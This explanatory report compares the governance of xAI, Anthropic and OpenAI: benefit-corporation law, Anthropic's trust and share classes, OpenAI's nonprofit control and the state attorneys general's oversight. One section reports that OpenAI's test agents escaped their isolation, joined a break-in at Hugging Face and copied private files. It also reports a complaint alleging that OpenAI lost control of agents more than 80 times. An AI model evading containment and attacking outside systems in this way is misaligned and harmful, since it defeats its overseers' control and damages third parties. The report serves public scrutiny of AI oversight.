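| Directors' duty | Balance three sets of interests | Consider seven listed factors, including the workforce, the community and the environment |
| Reporting | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to shareholders and on any public website the company has |
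| Who may sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2m in a listed company if that is less | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a share class, a 5% owner of its parent, or anyone the company's articles authorise |
| Vote needed to leave | A majority of voting shares, unless the charter requires more | Two-thirds of every share class, including classes that normally cannot vote |

Nevada benefit corporations must assess themselves against a standard written by an independent body, but nobody independent has to check the result. The right of directors to sue was also of little use at xAI because, as Fan and Nguyen note, Musk was its only director and would have had to sue himself.

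xAI gave up its benefit status on 9 May 2024. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. To leave, xAI had to delete the statement in its articles that it was a benefit corporation, with the approval of two-thirds of every class of its shares. Musk could have done this alone only if he held two-thirds of each class. Otherwise he needed his investors to agree. The employees, customers and communities whose interests he had been obliged to consider had no vote.

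Seventeen days later, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, at a valuation of $18 billion before the new money. Investors may have wanted the change, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. The old status had hardly restricted Musk, because he was the sole director and outsiders could not enforce the duty it imposed.

For about a year, few people seem to have noticed that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status. Its lawyers still described it as a public benefit corporation in a court case in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one that month. xAI did not resume the status when it merged with Musk's social network, X. Nevada's duty to publish an annual report applies only to benefit corporations, so it ended for xAI when the company gave up the status. Nevada's benefit corporation law does not require a company to tell the public that it has done so.

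## A trust that elects most of the board: Anthropic

xAI could drop its public purpose because nobody outside its board and shareholders had a say. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect four of its seven directors. They choose three of the four freely. The other director, whose vote could decide a split board, also needs the consent of a committee that Anthropic's founders will probably control.

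### Who the trustees are

Anthropic gave the trust its powers in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. It amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company wanted to give its directors good reason to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions could affect people far beyond Anthropic.

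Most trusts exist for named people, such as a couple's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no such people, so whoever sets it up has to give someone else the right to enforce it. At Anthropic, the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough have this right. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the trust's outside lawyers, who disclosed this in 2023. The quoted passage mentions no such right for the public, although the trust exists for humanity's benefit.

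The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic's executives chose the first five. The short term makes it easy to replace a poor trustee, but a trustee who annoys her colleagues could also lose her seat within a year.

When Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, one of the trust's five seats was empty. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had joined in June and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, so half of the sitting trustees had served for less than five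 months. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer a trustee.

If the trustees are to have no financial interest in the company, they cannot be paid in shares. They could still receive a fixed fee, which would stay the same if a safety delay lowered the share price.

Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trustees advance warning of certain actions. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. A warning gives the trustees time to make their case to the directors they elected.

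### From one seat to four

The trustees' share of the board grew in stages. When the board had five seats, The Information reported that the trust controlled one and would later control three. By October 2026, the trustees had the right to fill four of the seven seats.

The trustees had not filled all four seats. Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent and one of their appointees, left the board in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October.

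During those months, the trustees had a right to a majority of the board, but their appointees were only three of the six sitting directors because they had not replaced Kreps. The three were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Common shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the board had split evenly over a release, the charter would have let Dario Amodei break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest.

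The listing removed the board seat that preferred investors had filled on their own. Holders of Class A and Class F stock now vote together on all three directors whom the trustees do not choose, and the founders can outvote outside investors on each of them. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on the draft prospectus carried by The Straits Times, named the Amodei siblings for two of these seats and said that Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

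### Four classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. One, Class E, gives employees votes on limited matters. The table describes the other four, based on Lichtenberg and on Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a guide to the final prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists | Full | No end date |
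| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders; one share | 50.1% of general votes | None | After fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, followed by a 450-day transition; also if Founder LLC dissolves |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
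| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust; one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no vote on ordinary matters | None | No end date, but founders and shareholders can dissolve the trust |

Suppose every Class A shareholder backs a rival candidate for one of the three seats the trust does not control, and the founders vote their Class F share against her. She loses, 49.9% to 50.1%. Issuing more Class A stock would not change the result, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

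In practice, the founders' margin is much wider because they also own Class A stock. Each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. For all seven founders, that adds 11.2%, so they can cast about 61.3% of the vote if they act together.

No founder controls the Class F share alone. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that each of the seven has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can direct it. Four founders who together own roughly 6% of the company can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote. They would keep that power even if they gave away nearly all their stock.

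When the founders cannot reach a majority, their share splits in proportion to the Class A vote, if enough Class A holders take part. Suppose three founders support a candidate, three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A shareholders favour her by 60% to 40%, the Class F share splits the same way, and she wins with 60% of all votes. Public investors can fill these seats while Class F exists only when the founders are deadlocked.

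### After the founders leave

Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic begins a 450-day transition, after which it takes back the Class F share without paying for it. According to Reuters' account of the draft, founders' successors also count towards the minimum of three, so the founders' control could continue through their successors after they leave.

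Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors outside the trust's control, though not necessarily all at once. After Class F ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If each group included one of the three seats, a hostile investor who bought most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to win them all.

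Even then, the investor would have only three of the seven directors, because the trust keeps its seats when the founders' share disappears. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, the trustees must share power with the founders, most clearly over the seventh director.

### The seventh director

The trustees elect three directors on their own. They also nominate a seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of a CTV News story, reports that the founders are likely to control this committee. If the company and the trustees disagree about the seat, the safeguards include an employee vote, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic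 tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026).

The trust's power helped give the founders this influence. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Suppose the founders want to release a model immediately and the trustees want two more months of testing. The trustees cannot order a delay, so they need four of the board's seven votes. They persuade the three directors whom they chose freely, or replace them with people who agree. The three directors whom the founders back vote for release, so the seventh director decides.

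If the seventh director prefers a release, the trustees lose four to three, and they cannot replace that director unless the committee agrees. If the seventh director prefers to wait, the founders cannot easily force a change, because the power to remove a Class T director belongs to the trust. The seventh director may therefore be the most independent person on the board.

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them and might not manage to remove a majority. The directors do not have to follow the trustees' wishes, and some have a financial interest in the company. Hastings holds 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $781,000 at the offer price of $83, and Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. The rule against trustees having financial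 interests does not apply to the directors they elect.

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trustees. This was a useful position because it gave them the board's closest view of safety decisions.

### How the trust can end

In 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust's lawyers defended this arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a way to protect stockholders if the trustees acted badly. They added that the required majority would grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Reports before the listing put the threshold at 85%.

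Fortune (2026) described an academic paper arguing that this power amounted to a "kill switch" for investors. The paper still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

The rule appears to have changed with the listing. Dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to an NPR story republished by Head Topics, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Neither that story nor Libnanews' guide to the final prospectus mentions an 85% threshold, so it has probably been removed, but only the trust's own agreement could confirm this.

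If NPR's account is right, investors can no longer abolish the trust unless every founder agrees. This is strong protection against investor pressure. The trust is much more vulnerable if all the founders want it gone, and how vulnerable depends on which votes count towards the shareholder majority.

If the Class F share counts, seven founders voting together have a 50.1% majority. If only Class A stock counts, they start with about 22% of the vote and need the owners of roughly another 28% to join them. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor whose research on takeovers found little protection for workers, similarly told NPR that founders and employees could ally to "neutralize" the trustees' rights in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

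Such an alliance would be most tempting when a delay was expensive. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. But they may also have joined because they care about safety, and the company could struggle to keep them if it abolished a body it had created to protect its mission.

Anthropic has planned for the end of the trust's special stock. Reuters reports that the company's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions. But outsiders cannot enforce those provisions, so losing the trust would remove the main power held by people without a financial stake.

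Several documents that could settle these questions were still private in October 2026. They include the Trust Agreement, which governs the trust, and the Voting Agreement, which might commit the trustees to electing directors in a particular way. loops also mentions a private Investors' Rights Agreement, and argues that Anthropic should publish the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement immediately rather than wait for the listing.

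On 22 October, a *Wall Street Journal* report, published in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust's provisions as undisclosed and said that the trust could block important decisions. This could mean that the trustees can veto some matters directly, or only that the directors they elect can vote against a proposal. A direct veto would be far more useful to the trustees because it would not depend on the seventh director.

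### Weak, too close to management, or overshadowed?

Critics have long suspected that the trust has little real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that this might be immediately obvious to anyone who read the Trust Agreement. The terms disclosed since then make it less plausible that the trust is completely powerless, because the trustees can elect and remove three directors on their own. But Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point, according to Infobae.

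NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the trustees have no direct power to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They could try to remove him through the board, but would need four directors to agree. This limit has been a selling point for Anthropic. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. The arrangement will appeal to investors worried about a sudden crisis, but it also makes a reckless chief executive harder to remove.

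Another criticism is that the trustees are too close to management or lack the right expertise. Anthropic answers that they are independent, have no financial interest in the company and bring experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg does not describe any of the four trustees in October as having a career in AI safety. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

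The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and an experienced public official may do that well without being able to judge a model's test results. Bernanke and Fontaine also had established careers before they joined the trust, so they could resign in protest without losing their standing. But they would need good technical advice to know when a protest was justified, and much of it would probably come from Anthropic.

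The objection with the most evidence is that the founders now overshadow the trust. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders as giving up control of the board to outside experts. By the time of the listing, they had 50.1% of general votes and probably a say over the seventh director, and the trust could not be dissolved without them.

Anthropic defends founder control by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have worked together for years and left OpenAI to pursue their own approach to safety. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge weakens their financial interest in an early release but does not remove it. If a founder has a $20 billion stake, a 10% fall in the share price costs her $400 million of the part she keeps and the causes she has promised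 to support $1.6 billion.

The founders may be better judges of AI risk than the trustees or the public shareholders. Their control can also protect the trust from investors, who cannot dissolve it without the founders. But the trust was supposed to add a check by people who don't gain from a higher share price, and that check is weakest when all seven founders agree on a release.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

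Gadinis credits the trust with a part in Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Internal tests had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. The original Mythos remained available only to selected partners.

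Gadinis, a professor and outside expert on corporate law, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders "helped them delay the release of Mythos for several months". The claim rests on his interpretation alone. NPR's story describes no vote, request or warning by the trustees, and Reuters' report on the draft prospectus presents the limited release as Anthropic's own decision and does not link it to the trust.

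The trustees may have supported the decision privately, or their presence may have made the founders more willing to wait. But on Gadinis's account, the delay came when the founders felt that they were "leading the pack", and they wanted it too, so the trustees did not have to overrule anyone.

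## A nonprofit that controls the company: OpenAI

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which has a public mission, used its power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking the investors. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats in the reversal. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, but under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated in 2025.

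### A nonprofit board above a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors had a claim on the subsidiary's profits but no vote on its directors, because the nonprofit's board ran it.

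That claim stopped at the profit cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their stake. If one of them invested $10 million and her share of the profits reached $3 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap made a reckless bet on an enormous payoff less attractive, but an investor still far below it had the usual reasons to want revenue quickly.

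Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of advocacy groups and former OpenAI staff, lists other protections in the old structure. OpenAI had committed to a board with a majority of independent directors and had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. The nonprofit's directors could also dismiss the chief executive themselves, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

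### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. Sutskever and the outsiders made up a majority.

On Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night.

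On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in communication between them, and that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

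Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. About 500 people signed at first. Published totals range from nearly 670 of about 700 employees to more than 700 of about 770, so over nine in ten eventually signed. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Reuters reported the same day that some investors were considering suing the board.

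Late on Tuesday, the board agreed in principle to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the share sale went ahead.

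### Why the board gave way

One reading of these events is that investors overrode a board they had no legal power to replace. Nadella's offer of jobs at Microsoft meant that several hundred people could leave together and keep doing the same work, rather than having to find new jobs themselves. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The employees also stood to lose a chance to sell shares at a high price, so their financial interests matched the investors'.

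The other reading is that the directors failed to explain themselves and lost support throughout the company, even among people with no reason to obey investors. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, signed the letter. The directors did have evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Employees who cared about safety might have hesitated to sign if they had heard this on the Friday he was dismissed. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

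The board's poor explanation probably turned the staff against it, and Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave credible. Senior staff began resigning on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so the directors were already losing support because of their silence. The mass letter appeared within hours of Microsoft's offer and relied on it.

The episode shows that the directors' legal control was of little use once the company could not survive the consequences of their using it. It doesn't show whether a nonprofit can defend a safety limit, because the directors never cited one. A board that halts a release for a specific, published reason would have a better chance of keeping its staff, but it would face the same danger if a large investor offered to hire them.

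### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 conversion

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring.

OpenAI could not settle the matter with its investors alone, because it was a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,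 also investigated.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Negotiations over the details lasted until late October, when both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said that the talks had led to several changes and that OpenAI was better for them. The table follows the coalition's comparison.

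| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30bn | 26%, worth about $130bn, plus a right to more shares |
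| State oversight | Through the nonprofit's management of the business | Almost none over the business | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 commitments |

The coalition thought the result went against OpenAI's charitable mission but was much better than the original plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up day-to-day management but kept its say over safety.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

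The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms, and Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains nearly all of the same commitments. The Foundation holds Class N stock, a special class that gives its board the sole power to appoint the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation can also remove them.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other holders need the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. Even if they succeed, the Foundation chooses the replacement. Not For Private Gain still raises the concern that shareholders could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission.

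The business needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change, including altering the mission, selling the company and creating new stock that can elect directors. This requirement protects the Foundation from investors more than from its own board, which may give up the Foundation's Class N stock if doing so is consistent with the board's duty to the mission.

On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission. They are not allowed to consider losses to stockholders, such as the $300 million in lost sales that Marlow's directors could weigh against further testing.

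Directors could still find reasons to release a model. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A director who believes this can vote for a wide release without mentioning money. Another could argue that the mission depends on revenue. The rule also applies only to safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions those include.

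The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over what the business does on safety and security, which amounts to a veto. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business, but he may attend all the board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

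The wording is clearest about releases, but OpenAI trains and tests its models long before releasing them. The committee also oversees "model development", so it could arguably stop a dangerous test if it knew about the test in time.

A majority of the business's directors must be independent, meaning they cannot be employees, managers or anyone whose outside interests could compromise their judgment. The business's board decides who meets this standard. The Foundation had a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on its own board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

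The committee's members are part-time directors, but on paper they can have full-time experts whenever the Foundation's board insists on them. The clause on resources requires the business to give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, its board decides.

OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior executives must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the mission of the business, or a cut in its own Class N rights. Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same notice. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at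 the Foundation's expense. But the state has no veto, so an attorney general who wanted to block a change might have three weeks to get a court order.

Neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI breaks it, California can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines, though a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. The attorneys general also have general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could use these powers against the Foundation's directors for leaving a harmful director in place, or for allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

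Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, so the state has to influence the business mainly through the nonprofit. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken a promise can complain to Bonta's office but cannot enforce the memorandum.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

Many of these powers work only if the Foundation's directors are willing to act against the business, and most of those directors also sit on the business's board. At the conversion, all of them except Kolter sat on both boards. By October 2026, nine of the 11 did, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company. If the Foundation considered removing the business's board for rushing a release, those nine, including Altman, would be judging their own conduct.

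Directors who sit on both boards know the business well, so they may notice trouble sooner and avoid misjudging staff and investors as badly as OpenAI's board did in 2023. But a few shared directors could supply that knowledge without outnumbering the independent ones.

The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI adds to the problem. It was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and the Foundation will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Taylor presents the stake as a benefit, since a more successful OpenAI will leave the Foundation with more to spend on good causes. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the tenfold target will make the Foundation, and perhaps the committee, favour speed.

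Some directors also have personal interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. The report card cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. These interests are a reason to doubt the directors' independence, but they do not prove that anyone changed a safety decision for money.

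On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director without a seat on the business's board. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on that board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The report card describes his appointment, made about six weeks before the deadline, as only the bare minimum. He has had a career in AI safety research, which Anthropic's trustees appear to lack, but he has only one of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board.

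### What the committee has done

The clearest evidence of the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a second assessment, published that September. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data before its final review had caused delays at other times. He said nobody had pushed back.

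Kolter's testimony is firmer evidence than Stavros Gadinis's suggestion that Anthropic's trust helped delay Mythos, because Kolter was describing decisions he had taken part in. But he did not give enough detail to show when or why the committee stepped in. If nobody objected, the delays may also have done the company little harm. They show that the committee can slow a release, but not that it could do so while investors were demanding the release.

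The documents that define the committee's powers are private, including a board resolution from September 2024 and the contract that creates the approval right. Of OpenAI's 20 commitments, the coalition rated five as met and eight only as "presumed" met, because this secrecy kept outsiders from checking them. It rated three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit resources, and the independent majority. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

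The coalition's main reason for doubting the mission-only rule was an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to communicate. Around 700 then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on its servers and copied private files. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

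OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. These were safety and security decisions, so the mission-only rule should have covered them if they reached the directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these problems.

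OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by mid-September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

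The committee's role in the pauses that followed is just as unclear. In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached the company's critical level of hacking ability. This was not one of the two formal delays in Kolter's testimony, which he had given three months earlier. It is not public whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or was only told about it. The committee had the final say over releases, so it could have stopped Astra's launch in early September but evidently did not.

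Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the business. Taylor testified at the trial that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research. The nonprofit does not need to do that research itself, but its committee has to judge it, and for that it needs experts who do not report to the managers responsible for the research.

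### What the attorneys general have done

Before the attack, critics had asked California to step in. In May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to ask Bonta to value the nonprofit's assets independently and to check whether its board gave enough protection against conflicts of interest. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition, wanted him to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

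After the attack, the states moved faster. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand for information by 15 states. Delaware had also served a subpoena by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

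On 16 November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the business. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight and misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

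Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published independent reports and cooperated with Bonta's office.

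California could have brought these claims against a company that no nonprofit controlled. They may be easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only rule, since a court can examine what happened in the tests without deciding what directors were thinking. But the state sued four months after the attack, while the committee could have acted before the attack if it had known about the warning signs in June.

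The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. If the accusation is true, the regular meetings the memorandum requires have not given the state the information it needs.

Relying on attorneys general is also politically risky, because they are elected in both states and a successor may care less about OpenAI's promises. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a wave of ads in the Democratic primary for Jennings's office.

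California has its own reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to remain in the state among the concessions Bonta had won. Investment in AI has since helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for half of that investment. Bonta sued anyway, but doing so did not require giving up the tax revenue. An order halting OpenAI's most profitable work would be a harder choice for the state.

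## Votes and collective action by employees of AI developers

OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to their own tests more than four months before California sued, but their jobs gave them no vote on whether the tests should continue. Anthropic gives its employees some votes through the Class E stock in its charter.

### Anthropic's Class E stock

Anthropic's Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on limited matters and no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit. Founders hold their power separately through Founder LLC, which is a small group. Wise notes that it excludes Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder".

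thezvi reads the prospectus as making Class E votes almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Suppose two engineers each own $5 million of stock. If one has pledged $4 million and the other $500,000, the first has about eight times as many votes. An early employee who has pledged $40 million out of $100 million has ten times as many votes as the first engineer, even though she is keeping $60 million. This favours people who joined early, because they tend to have more stock to pledge.

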